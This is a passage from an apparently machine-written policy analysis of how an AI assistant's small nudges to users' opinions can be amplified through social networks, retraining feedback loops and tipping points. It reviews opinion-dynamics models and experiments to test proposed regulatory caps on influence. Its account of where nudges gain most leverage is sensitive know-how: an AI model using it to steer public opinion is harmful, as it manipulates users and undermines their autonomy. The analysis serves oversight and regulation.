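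In a population of a million with one forceful agent, suppose that anyone who meets the agent moves halfway towards its opinion, but the agent moves halfway towards theirs in only one meeting out of ten. The agent's opinion then counts ten times as much as an ordinary person's, which is only a thousandth of a percent of the total. If the agent moves towards the other person's opinion in only one meeting out of a million, its opinion counts as much as everyone else's combined. An AI assistant may be close to this second case if its users have little influence on it.

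Acemoglu and colleagues found that the influence of forceful agents depends heavily on the structure of the network. In "fast-mixing" networks, which have many routes between any two people, forceful agents hear from the rest of society before they can spread an extreme view very far. In one class of these networks, their influence vanishes as the population grows, if their number stays fixed and none of them has a global impact. An assistant with ten million users doesn't meet these conditions, so a large population alone offers no protection.

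In networks of separate clusters with few links between them, a forceful agent hears mainly from people it has already influenced, so nothing moderates its view. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a leader who gets all their information from a small circle and influences everyone else. Every member of the circle has the same excess influence, even those with no link to the leader, because opinions inside the circle blend before they spread. An AI system that nudged an obscure member would therefore affect society as much as one that nudged the leader's closest adviser, and a provider that looked only at follower counts would miss this.

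The model leaves out innate opinions, so it probably exaggerates how far a forceful agent can shift people's opinions over a lifetime. It also describes final agreement, which a real population might take decades to reach. But it captures the risk that the mean depends heavily on a few people or systems, which the gain formula for balanced networks omits.

### Votes that spread between friends

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports the largest field experiment on this kind of spread. The experiment tested how a Facebook message affected turnout among adult users in the United States on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. About 60 million people saw a reminder to vote, with a button to report that they had voted and pictures of up to six friends who had already pressed it. About 611,000 saw the reminder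 without the pictures, and 613,000 saw nothing. The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

The message with pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points compared with no message, and the message without pictures had no measurable effect. Bond and colleagues also compared people whose friends had received the message with people whose friends had not. Each close friend who had received it raised a person's chance of voting by 0.224 percentage points. Users had on average about ten close friends, defined by how often they interacted on the site, and the other 139 friends made no detectable difference to turnout. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends.

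Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election with 15 million matched users. They estimated that it produced 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 through close friends.

If we count the direct votes as the nudges put in, the gain was 5.7 in 2010 and 3 in 2012. Both figures are very uncertain, mainly because calculating them means dividing by a small direct effect. The 95% confidence interval for the direct effect in 2010 runs from about 0.06 to 0.72 points, so even if the estimate for friends were exactly right, the gain could be anywhere from 3.5 to more than 30. The same calculation for 2012 gives a range of about 2 to 18.

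The results are also hard to reconcile with averaging. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a one-off shift cannot grow as it spreads. If ten close friends each become 0.39 points more likely to vote and a person averages over them, that person's chance of voting rises by at most 0.39 points, or 0.039 per friend. The 2010 estimate is nearly six times as large, and the 2012 estimate is about twice what averaging allows. Random variation could explain some of the excess. When the researchers randomly reshuffled who had received the message, 95% of the resulting estimates for close friends lay between −0.181 and 0.174, not far below the actual estimate of 0.224. But voting may also spread differently from opinions. Friends can remind each other to vote or go to the polling station together, and the effects of repeated reminders may add up instead of being averaged.

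If influence adds up across friends in this way, a cap of u on each user no longer guarantees that nobody moves by more than u. Someone with ten close friends could receive their own nudge and ten more. The experiment shows that a small nudge from a platform can spread to people's friends outside a simulation. It doesn't show that influence on opinions adds up this way, since it measured only whether people voted, and the message did not favour a party. It also suggests that close friendships matter much more than the total number of connections, so the many simulations that weight every follower link equally may put the influence in the wrong places.

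### How well anyone knows λ and W

Researchers can measure influence directly in small groups, but not across ten million users. *Randomized opinion dynamics over networks* (2018) describes an experiment by Friedkin and Johnsen in which participants divided chips among the people they had talked to, to show how much each had influenced them.

Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, measured how far people move towards a group's opinion online. Their 861 participants, in groups of six, estimated the share of a colour in a picture or the number of objects in it. They then saw the others' estimates and revised their own twice. Most moved less than halfway towards the group's mean, and they moved less the second time. In the colour task, the median distance from the group's mean fell from 5.5 points to 4.2 and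 then 3.5.

These three medians allow a rough estimate of λ. If all participants are equally stubborn and also give some fixed weight to their own latest estimate, λ is about 0.23, and a nudge repeated in every round would add up to about 4.4 times its size. But if the last median had been 3.4 instead of 3.5, λ would be 0.15 and the factor 6.7, and with a median of 3.6, λ would be 0.30 and the factor 3.3. If a system slanted only other people's estimates, the factor at λ = 0.23 would be about 1, because people also rely on their own latest estimate, which the system has not edited. The task also had a correct answer, and the researchers deliberately left out political and religious questions, on which people may be much more stubborn.

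Estimating W from the opinions people express is also difficult because some data are compatible with every possible W, according to *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020). If everyone starts with the same opinion, or if everyone is completely stubborn, opinions never change, no matter who listens to whom. A regulator would therefore learn least about the network from issues on which people agree or never change their minds, but a new AI system might still have an effect on those issues.

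Any estimate of λ also goes out of date. In the Twitter climate debate, Achitouv and colleagues found that about 2.5% of accounts switched sides from one week to the next between January and March 2022, but only 1.3% between July and September. Of the 114,000 accounts active in the later period, 77,400 had not been active in the earlier one, and most of these newcomers were climate denialists who seldom changed sides. A λ estimated in the first period would therefore have described a rather different population from the one active in the second. Their measurements also have a weakness, because they inferred both people's opinions and their contacts from the same retweets. A user who starts retweeting denialists appears to change sides and acquire denialist contacts at the same moment.

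Models of this general kind have a poor record of prediction. Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, fitted four of them to early waves of the European Social Survey, but none successfully predicted later waves. Most of them "froze" during fitting, meaning they predicted no change at all. The Friedkin-Johnsen model was not among the four, and the test is hard to pass when opinions change little. In simulations, even the model that had produced the data could do worse than a prediction of no change. Still, a regulator should not trust the second digit of a gain calculated from a model that has not passed a test like this.

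Trials with scattered volunteers do not solve the problem, because they can make influence seem to fade faster than it would if everyone used the system. Suppose people have a stubbornness of 0.1 and split the remaining weight, giving half to their own latest opinion and half to their friends' opinions combined. If a trial nudges one person, about 45% of the nudge is left after the next update, because the friends have not moved and pull the person back. If the system nudges everyone, 90% is left. When the nudge is repeated at every update, the total shift grows to less than twice the size of a single nudge in the trial, but to ten times that size when everyone is nudged.

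Randomizing whole communities would avoid this. Researchers could give an assistant to everyone in some towns and to nobody in others. They could then compare the difference between the two groups of towns with the assistant's effect on scattered volunteers elsewhere. The ratio would show how much social influence adds, without estimates of λ or W. The study would need many towns with few links to one another. If the assistant were already in general use, residents of half the towns would also have to give it up.

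## Feedback between an AI system and its users

The calculation for edited posts assumed that the AI system never changes, but providers train new versions on recent text and on users' reactions to earlier versions. If users' opinions have shifted, the next version may shift too and then influence them further. Premise 4 therefore needs a gain that stays finite in a feedback loop, where the same influence can circulate repeatedly.

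In the earlier example with a gain of 6.2, the system moved every post 5% of the way towards its neutral point, and everyone had a stubbornness of 0.1. Now suppose that whenever the mean opinion rises by one point, retraining raises the neutral point by k points. The gain becomes

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)(1 − k))

where m is again the share of an opinion that survives an edit. Without learning, a slant of 0.08 points per post kept the mean within half a point. The table shows what the same slant does once the system learns.

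| k | Gain | Shift in the mean from a slant of 0.08 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no learning) | 6.2 | 0.5 points |
| 1 | 9 | 0.7 points |
| 2 | 16 | 1.3 points |
| 3 | 90 | 7 points |
| 3.3 | no limit | to the end of the scale |

If k is 1, the system follows the population exactly, and the gain of 9 equals (1 − λ)/λ. The safe caps for systems that do not learn were based on this limit, so they also work for a system that follows its users exactly, but they fail if the system exaggerates its users' shifts.

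### The small-gain theorem

Control engineers have a general result for feedback loops, called the small-gain theorem. If each part of a loop is stable on its own, the connected system is also stable, provided that influence shrinks on its way round the loop. A part is stable in this sense if it returns to rest when nothing disturbs it, and if a limited disturbance can push it only a limited distance.

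The two parts in the example are the users and the AI system, and both are at rest when they are at their baseline. Raising the neutral point by one point eventually raises the mean opinion by 0.31 points, which is 5% of a point multiplied by the gain of 6.2. If k is 2, raising the mean opinion by one point raises the neutral point by two. A gain matrix records both effects:

| | From the users | From the AI system |
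|---|---|---|
| Effect on the users | 0 | 0.31 |
| Effect on the AI system | 2 | 0 |

For a matrix without negative entries, the spectral radius is the largest factor by which the matrix can multiply a list of numbers while keeping their proportions. Suppose the mean opinion is 0.394 points from its baseline and the neutral point is 1 point from its own. Applying the matrix turns these distances into 0.31 and 0.788, so both shrink by a factor of 0.79, which is the spectral radius. A full loop takes two such steps and leaves 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.62 of the influence, which equals the product of the two gains, 0.31 × 2. With two parts, the spectral radius is below 1 exactly when this product is below 1, so one gain can be well above 1 if the other is small enough.

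Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005), in *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, proved a version of the small-gain theorem for systems with any number of parts. If the gains are linear, so that twice the push has twice the effect, the whole system is stable when the spectral radius of the gain matrix is below 1. The matrix also gives the total effect of a push, because each pass around the feedback loop adds less than the last. The theorem is the closest existing tool to what a regulator needs, because it turns limits on separate parts into a limit on the whole.

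The theorem applies only if every part is stable, which rules out a population with no stubbornness. Applying it also requires knowing an upper limit for each gain, and for society these limits depend on the same poorly known λ and W as before. Stability is also a weak guarantee, since a system with k = 3 passes the test even though learning makes its effect on the mean more than 14 times as large. The condition is only sufficient, so a system that fails it may still be stable.

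When gains are nonlinear, influence has to shrink by a definite margin. Dashkovskiy and colleagues give an example with two parts, where a push of size s comes back as s(1 − e^(−s)). This is always less than s, but the proportional gap narrows as s grows, so a constant outside push of only 0.0005 is enough to hold both parts at about 10.

Checking each feedback loop separately is not always enough to show that the whole system is stable. Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2009), in *Small Gain Theorems for Large Scale Systems*, distinguish parts that respond to the sum of the influences on them from parts that respond only to the largest. If only the largest counts, the system is stable as long as influence shrinks around every loop. If influences add up, many weak loops can be unstable together. Suppose an AI system is linked to 100 users, and the loop through each user returns 1.1% of any influence.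 The returns from a push to the system then add up to 110% of the original push.

Machine-learning researchers study a related loop, called performative prediction, in which a model changes the data that its provider will use to train the next one. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a condition similar to small gain. Repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if ρ, a number that is large when the model strongly affects the data, is below 1. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove without such a condition that a broad class of learning algorithms reaches a stable equilibrium however people respond. But equilibrium here only means that the models' predictions look optimal in hindsight, on data that the models helped to create. A model could move a population's opinions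 by 20 points and still count as stable if it predicted the new opinions perfectly.

### When an AI repeats people's beliefs back to them

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) analyse a feedback loop between language models and many users. They suggest that the models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users and then learn the reinforced beliefs. Eventually a population may settle on a false belief that new evidence can hardly change, an outcome they call lock-in.

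In their model, N agents estimate an unknown number. In every round, each agent takes a new, imperfect measurement and hears what other agents believe and how certain they are. Certainty takes the form of precision, the reciprocal of the variance, which grows as measurements accumulate. A trust matrix shows how far each agent discounts the others. With a trust of 1, an agent takes another's stated precision at face value; with 0.1, it counts only a tenth of it; and with 0, it ignores the other agent. An agent's precision in the next round is

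precision from its own measurements + sum of (trust × precision) over the other agents

and its new belief is the average of all these beliefs, weighted by the same amounts.

The agents' mistake is to treat everything they hear as independent evidence. If a user tells the AI what they believe and the AI's answer reflects that belief, the user counts the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from a user who has become more confident for no good reason. Measurements add real evidence at a steady rate, but double counting can multiply the apparent evidence in every round until new measurements barely matter.

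Qiu and colleagues prove that if the spectral radius of the trust matrix is below 1, every agent's belief approaches the truth with probability 1. If it is above 1, at least one agent's belief approaches the truth with probability 0, and if the matrix is also invertible, this is true of every agent. As printed, the theorem refers to each agent's private estimate, which uses only the agent's own measurements and so always approaches the truth. It should presumably refer to the belief that combines these measurements with what others say, because that is the belief the proof is about.

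They then consider one AI and N − 1 users who talk only to the AI. Let a be the AI's trust in each user and h each user's trust in the AI. The spectral radius is the square root of (N − 1)ah, so lock-in occurs if

(N − 1) × a × h > 1

With 101 agents, a × h has to exceed 0.01, so mutual trust just above 0.1 is enough. At exactly 0.1, beliefs still approach the truth. Qiu and colleagues tested this with 15 simulations at each of three values of the left-hand side. At 0.9, beliefs converged on the truth. At 1.0, they still tended towards it but became overconfident. At 1.1, they settled on a false value in every simulation.

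The false value may be close to the truth. If the AI relies mainly on a million users with independent errors, the average of their first few measurements could already be very accurate, so the group would lock in a belief that is only slightly wrong. A slant that affects everyone in the same direction would not average out.

The same equations show what happens if the AI slants everything it tells users by a small amount ε. If mutual trust is below the threshold, the users' own measurements keep correcting their beliefs, and the final error is less than ε / (1 − (N − 1)ah). This bound is the same kind of sum over laps as in the small-gain theorem. With 100 users, the final error is about 0.4ε when mutual trust is 0.05, 4.3ε when it is 0.09, and 49ε when it is 0.099. Above 0.1, the error keeps growing. A provider could comply with a cap on the slant of each answer in all these cases, so the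 cap limits the total error only if something also keeps mutual trust well below the threshold.

### Adding up evidence or averaging it

The number of users appears in the condition because the AI adds up their evidence. If its trust in each user is always 0.1, its combined trust in them is 10 with 100 users and one million with ten million users. If the AI averages their evidence instead, it treats the users' typical belief as a single source with a fixed trust, such as 10. The table shows the upper limit on each user's trust in the AI.

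| Users | If the AI adds up evidence | If the AI averages it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 10 million | 0.000001 | 0.1 |

A budget that was safe for a small pilot study could therefore be 100,000 times too large after a national launch, even though no single exchange had changed. Averaging users' evidence instead of adding it up avoids this. *Nonlinear small-gain theorems for input-to-state stability of infinite interconnections* (Mironchenko, Kawan and Glück, 2020) describes how engineers can handle networks of unknown size by proving stability for an infinite network. For linear gains, a spectral radius below 1 is again enough, though some other conditions that work for finite networks fail for infinite ones. An AI that adds up evidence with a fixed trust in each user would fail such a test if users trusted it at all.

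Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust usually falls as a group grows, and remark that five friends may influence someone more than a poll of five million people. Language models also probably average people's views more than they add them up, because a model that fits its training data learns roughly what share of people hold a view, and doubling the amount of data does not change this share.

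The condition also covers users who differ from one another. If trust levels are fixed, the product of the AI's trust in each user and that user's trust in the AI, summed over all users, must be less than 1. A user whose conversations never enter the training data adds nothing to this sum, however much they trust the AI.

Averaging prevents runaway growth, but it can still shift a population's beliefs. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI to DeGroot's model. At each step, the AI mixes its previous output with a weighted average of people's beliefs, and people mix the AI's output with what they hear from one another. The weights in each average add up to 1, so beliefs converge, but the consensus depends on whose beliefs the AI learns from.

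For example, suppose two equally large groups have opinions of 60 and 40. People give 90% of their attention to their own group and 10% to the other, so without an AI they would agree on 50. If an AI learns only from the first group and replaces half of its output at each step, and everyone gives it 10% of their attention, the consensus is 54. The AI only repeats what the first group believes, yet it moves the mean by four points, eight times the half-point bound in the nuclear example. Nobody in this model is stubborn, so the spectral radius is exactly 1 and nothing brings the mean back to 50.

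A provider might try to correct this by reweighting the training data. Acemoglu and colleagues ask which weights would bring the consensus closer to the average of everyone's private information than it would be without the AI. The provider does not know exactly how divided society is or who uses the AI, so the weights have to work across a range of possibilities. Such weights exist if the AI updates slowly enough, but practically none do if it updates too quickly, because it then keeps learning from beliefs it has just shaped. Separate AI systems that each learn from one community or about one topic improve learning in all the cases Acemoglu and colleagues study, even with rapid updating.

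### Simulated agents and real chat logs

Qiu and colleagues also tested their hypothesis with language models in place of equations. They gave each of 100 agents, played by GPT-4.1 Nano, a belief about a topic from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline benefits future generations. The same model played a supposedly expert authority that got its views from the agents. The agents consulted it in every round and updated their beliefs. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1, at about 0.1 or 0.9. In one run, the average belief started near 0.5 and ended around 0.9.

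The instructions may explain part of this. They told the agents that the authority had expertise and required them to take an unambiguous stance instead of calling the issue complex. Agents under such instructions could drift towards an extreme even if the loop itself only made their beliefs more alike.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They arranged 5.4 million concepts from these conversations in a tree and measured diversity by how distantly related two randomly chosen concepts were. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion. If users and models reinforce each other's ideas, the diversity of users' messages should begin to fall faster whenever a model version trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

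On the main measure, this happened at all three updates that could be tested. Other results were less clear. Over the whole year, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1% of users, the estimated effect of an update on diversity was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two, which did not include the main measure.

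Qiu and colleagues are not certain why diversity drops at updates, and they call the evidence preliminary. Something else may have changed at about the same time, or a new version may attract different uses. The data also show which subjects people wrote about, not what they believed, and people can start writing about immigration without changing their minds about it. A regulator therefore cannot use these results to estimate how strong the loop is.

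Some forces also work against lock-in. Qiu and colleagues mention that models can acquire abilities without learning them from people, and that people check facts. They also suggest that users may discover more varied uses for the models over time, which could explain some of the increases in diversity. How strong these forces are compared with the feedback loop is an open question.

### Experiments on people and simulated groups

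Qiu and colleagues cite experiments by Glickman and Sharot (2024) suggesting that a feedback loop between people and AI can amplify biases as well as preserve them. They point out that such evidence comes from artificial laboratory tasks, such as sorting images into two categories. People may adopt an AI's view of an unfamiliar image much more readily than its view of nuclear power.

The finding still matters for the caps, because an AI that exaggerates a bias it learns from people has a k above 1, where the safe caps fail. Researchers would have to follow the loop for at least two laps to find out whether it settles, because the first lap can look the same either way. Suppose an AI trained on people's judgments increases their bias by 3 points, and a second AI trained on the changed judgments adds another 1.5. If each lap keeps adding half as much as the one before, the total is 6 points.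 If the second lap adds 3.3 points instead, then in a linear model each lap adds more than the last and the total has no limit.

*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, October 2026) uses simulations to examine how an AI's influence depends on its behaviour and on the group. Language models played all the people as well as the AI. In 50,000 group discussions, the simulated people rated 50 controversial statements on a five-point scale, including one about whether parents should be allowed to genetically modify their unborn children. They exchanged views over seven rounds, with or without an AI, and remembered only the last four responses they had heard. Some groups had four very similar people, and others had seven people with more varied backgrounds.

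In the varied groups, an AI instructed to be neutral changed the final ratings by an average of 0.069, or about 1.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. An AI instructed to disagree changed them by 0.123 when it was given no information about the person, and by 0.098 when it was given only their latest answer. When it was given the person's profile, which included details such as their religion, the change was 0.211, or about 5.3 points.

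These figures are averages of absolute differences, so they show how far ratings moved but not in which direction. Random variation also produces differences above zero, so part of the 0.069 may be noise. The study did not test the learning loop, since nobody retrained the AI on the discussions. Grisold and Schneider treat the results as hypotheses to test on real people, who may respond quite differently from language models.

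If the results carry over to people, they would make a gain harder to measure. The neutral AI changed ratings by 0.123 in the groups of similar people, nearly twice as much as in the varied groups. Grisold and Schneider think that similar people push one another towards extremes and that a neutral voice interrupts this. A provider that tested such an AI only in varied groups would underestimate how far it moves like-minded ones. The AI's influence would also count against a cap on movement, even though it would draw people back towards the middle.

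## Tipping points, where a small influence can have a large effect

Most of the calculations behind premise 4 assumed that people respond in proportion, so that half the nudge has half the effect. Many decisions don't work like that. For example, people either join a protest against a power station or stay at home, and some go only once enough others have gone. If a protest is about to take off, a tiny nudge may start it, and the gain then has no upper limit.

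### A crowd in a square

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes a hypothetical crowd of 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, the next has a threshold of 1, the next 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second. Two rioters bring in the third, and eventually all 100 people are rioting.

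If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but one rioter wouldn't be enough for anyone else to join. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the number of rioters would fall from 100 to one.

An AI system could tip such a crowd with a single exchange. Suppose thresholds need not be whole numbers and the second person's is 1.0001. If a conversation lowers it by 0.0001, the other 99 people riot. A cap of 0.00001 would prevent this riot, but not one in a crowd where the second person's threshold is 1.00001. No cap above zero can keep the effect within a fixed multiple of the influence for every crowd, because some crowd is always close enough to its tipping point to exceed that multiple. A cap can still protect a particular crowd, such as one where the second person's threshold is 1.3 and nothing happens until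 someone lowers it by 0.3.

Tipping points may also occur in opinions, which a population bound applies to, and not only in actions such as riots. People may keep an unpopular opinion to themselves until enough others have voiced it. Granovetter's examples include voting, since some people support a candidate only if many others already do.

The jump also occurs with a less artificial set of thresholds. Granovetter considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25. As the standard deviation increases, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. An increase from 12.2 to 12.3 is enough to cross this point, although it changes people's thresholds by less than 0.1 on average and leaves the mean at 25. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) describes the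 same sensitivity in the spread of new technologies, where small changes in thresholds can determine whether everyone adopts a technology or no one does.

### Cascades that rarely happen

In a large population, people see only what their own contacts do. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) assumes that people switch once a certain share of their contacts have switched. If that share is 18%, one contact is enough to switch someone with five contacts, but not someone with six. A single person can start a large cascade only if enough of the people whom one contact can switch are connected to one another.

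For random networks with this threshold, Watts's formula gives a condition much like the small-gain theorem. If people have five contacts on average, each contact leads to about 1.3 further contacts through easily moved people, so a cascade can grow. If they have eight, the figure is 0.3 and the cascade dies out. *On Watts' Cascade Model with Random Link Weights* (2012) proves a similar condition for a wider class of networks.

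Near the upper limit, where people have almost too many contacts for cascades to spread, large cascades are rare but enormous. Watts simulated 1,000 small disturbances in networks of 1,000 people with about six contacts each. Only one grew into a large cascade, which spread through almost the whole network. A provider that ran 100 such tests would have a 90% chance of seeing no large cascade.

### When a stronger message has less effect

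Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, found a tipping point in a model where opinions change gradually. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and a recommendation system tries to move everyone to 1. It can broadcast the same recommendation, at position v, to everyone at every step. People partly average their contacts' opinions and partly respond to the recommendation:

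x(t+1) = aWx(t) + (1 − a)ψ

The weight a, between 0 and 1, is how much people listen to one another. The response of person i to the recommendation is

ψ_i = v × exp(−α(v − x_i)²)

The weight a person gives a recommendation is largest when the recommendation matches their opinion, and it shrinks smoothly as the two move apart. The sensitivity α sets how quickly it shrinks. This is a gradual version of the cut-off in bounded-confidence models.

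If everyone holds the same opinion x, it stops changing when x = v × exp(−α(v − x)²), where v is the recommendation and α is the sensitivity. One solution is always x = v, where everyone agrees with the recommendation. At a sensitivity of 4, this is the only solution as long as v is below 0.7835. Above that value, two more appear (a fold bifurcation). One is stable and much further from the recommendation, and the other is unstable and separates the two stable outcomes.

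The table applies these equations to a group in which everyone starts at 0 and a is 0.5.

| Position of the broadcast | Change after one step | Final opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.092 | 0.50 |
| 0.78 | 0.034 | 0.78 |
| 0.79 | 0.033 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.018 | 0.05 |

A cap on the strength of a message can increase its influence. Although the broadcast at 0.9 is closest to the target of 1, it leaves people's final opinion furthest from that target. If a regulator forbade broadcasts above 0.75, the provider would have to switch from 0.9 to 0.75, and the final opinion would rise from 0.05 to 0.75.

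A cap on measured nudges avoids part of this problem, because the broadcast at 0.9 also has the smallest initial effect. But the broadcasts at 0.78 and 0.79 have almost the same initial effect and very different final effects, so testing a single exchange would not reveal the tipping point.

Grünter and colleagues also identify a region without this problem. If v is below e^(1/2)/√(2α), or about 0.583 at a sensitivity of 4, they prove that the population settles at v wherever it starts. For v between 0.583 and 0.7835, they prove only that there is a single outcome in which everyone agrees, and conjecture that there is no outcome with lasting disagreement. Even where the outcome is predictable, the shift can be large. A broadcast at 0.58 would move a neutral population by 29 points on a 0–100 scale, 58 times the half-point bound in the nuclear example.

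The tipping point depends on a questionable feature of the formula. When someone rejects a recommendation completely, ψ is close to zero, so the recommendation pulls their opinion towards 0 instead of leaving it unchanged. If rejected recommendations had no effect, every broadcast would eventually bring the group to v, though perhaps very slowly. A strong pull towards people's innate opinions (stubbornness) could create a similar tipping point, but Grünter and colleagues leave that for future work. They have tested the model only in simulations.

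Personalized recommendations avoid the tipping point. Grünter and colleagues prove that a system which always chooses the recommendation with the largest immediate effect on each person eventually brings everyone to 1, the system's goal. It recommends 0.35 to someone at 0 and adjusts the recommendation as their opinion moves. The population responds smoothly and predictably.

### Songs, votes and names

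Experiments on real people show that small early differences can persist and grow, though seldom as dramatically as in Granovetter's crowd. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) invited 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, to a website where they could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. About a fifth saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

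The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people per world. Every song started with no downloads, so differences between worlds came from chance and people influencing each other. In both experiments, popular songs were more dominant in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and a song's share of downloads varied more from world to world. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, where the website listed songs in order of popularity. The songs that did best when people chose independently rarely did badly in the worlds, and those that did worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

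These results are evidence against a regulator's assumption that random differences will average out. They also show that the way a platform displays popularity can change how strongly people influence one another, even if the platform recommends nothing. But nobody deliberately nudged the participants, so the experiments cannot be used to calculate a gain. The worlds were also small, with an average of only about 20 downloads per song in each, so a few early downloads could make a visible difference. Most people also have firmer views on nuclear power than on unfamiliar bands, so their opinions on it may be harder to shift.

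*Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, reversed the popularity ranking so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. However, the reversal did not last for the market as a whole, partly because the very best songs recovered. People's own preferences limited the effect of even this large intervention.

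In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen new comments on a social news site a single false vote, either up or down, and compared them with comments they had left alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments. A false up-vote made the first person to see a comment 32% more likely to vote it up, and raised its final rating by 25% on average. Other users corrected the false down-votes. The increase occurred on some subjects, including politics, but not on others.

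The average rise of 25% lasts, but it isn't a tipping point. The asymmetry between up-votes and down-votes is a bigger problem for influence budgets. A system that gives out equal numbers of false up-votes and down-votes has zero directional bias but still raises the average rating, so a regulator who limits only directional bias would miss the effect.

Damon Centola and colleagues looked for a tipping point in a 2018 study. They placed 194 participants in ten online groups and paid them for agreeing with a partner on a name for a person in a picture. Once a group had settled on a name, a minority planted by the researchers insisted on a different one. Minorities of less than about a quarter of the group failed to change the name, while larger ones generally succeeded. A quarter of a group of 24 is six people, so adding one person to a minority of five could change the outcome.

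This experiment is the clearest evidence of a threshold, but its design made one more likely. Participants earned money only when they agreed, so switching became worthwhile once enough others had switched. Someone who changes their mind about nuclear power gains much less from matching the majority. The experiment is therefore more relevant to unwritten rules, such as which opinions people feel able to express at work, than to opinions themselves. The planted minority also never changed their position, whereas a typical nudge makes someone only slightly more favourable to one side.

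### Do varied thresholds smooth the response?

Supporters of influence budgets can reply that real thresholds vary and people do not follow them exactly, so the average response should be gradual. Granovetter's calculations partly support this. Suppose crowds of 100 form at random in a city where 1% of people have each threshold from 0 to 99. In 37% of crowds nobody is willing to start, and in another 14% one person starts but nobody has a threshold of 1. More than half of the crowds end with at most one rioter. If an AI system raised the share of people willing to start from 1% to 1.1%, the share of crowds with no starter would fall only from 37% to 33%.

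Averaging over crowds helps when a population consists of thousands of separate groups, but a country that holds one referendum is more like a single crowd. What matters then is how closely thresholds cluster. Let d be the largest share of the population, in percentage points, whose thresholds lie within any one-point range. If a system lowers everyone's threshold by s points, at most d × s percentage points join directly. Each percentage point of new participants then brings in at most another d. If d is below 1, the total is at most

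d × s / (1 − d)

and the gain is finite. In Granovetter's first crowd, d is exactly 1, which is why a tiny change has such a large effect. For a normal distribution, d is about 40 divided by the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 50 points, d is 0.8 and the gain is at most 4. But thresholds would have to be extremely varied. If their mean was 50, about one person in six would act alone and another one in six would never join at all.

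Below that level, more varied thresholds can make a crowd more likely to tip. The crowd with a mean threshold of 25 tipped because its thresholds became more varied. Watts found that large cascades occur in a wider range of networks when thresholds vary more, because people with low thresholds can also be well connected. But more variation in the number of contacts made random networks less vulnerable.

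Randomness in people's behaviour does not necessarily prevent a crowd from tipping. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let people join before their threshold was reached or hold back after it was, on average about 3% of the time. Without this randomness, small differences in who turned up decided the outcome for crowds of 100 with a mean threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. About a quarter of these crowds reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. With the randomness added, all of them reached full participation within about 25 rounds.

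The outcome became much more predictable, but it was also the largest possible. In other crowds, where nobody would otherwise have started, random behaviour sometimes set off a cascade, and Macy and Evtushenko found no case where it stopped a cascade that would have succeeded. The effect was stronger in larger groups. Crowds of 1,000 reached full participation within ten rounds, so a national population may get even less protection from randomness.

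### A bound stated as a probability

A regulator could instead require that the probability of exceeding the population bound stay below, say, 1%, which resembles the weaker promise for close elections. An advantage of this rule is that adding the probabilities for each issue gives an upper limit on the total risk, even when the effects are out of proportion to the nudges. If an assistant discusses 1,000 issues and has at most a 0.001% chance of tipping opinion on each, the chance that it tips any of them is at most 1%.

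Estimating such small probabilities is the difficult part. A regulator would need about 300,000 independent tests without a single cascade to show with 95% confidence that the probability of one is below 0.001%. It can't run that many tests on a society, so it has to estimate the probability with a model.

Such models exist for simple cases. *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (2026) studies the probability that one instigator sets off a large cascade when the average prediction is that nothing will happen. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (2026) shows that, for a two-parameter family of threshold distributions, a single instigator is not enough for large-scale action if both parameters are at least 1. Both papers assume that the distribution of thresholds is known, but a regulator would have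 to estimate it. In Granovetter's second crowd, an error of 0.1 in the standard deviation can change the answer completely.

### Stricter caps near a threshold

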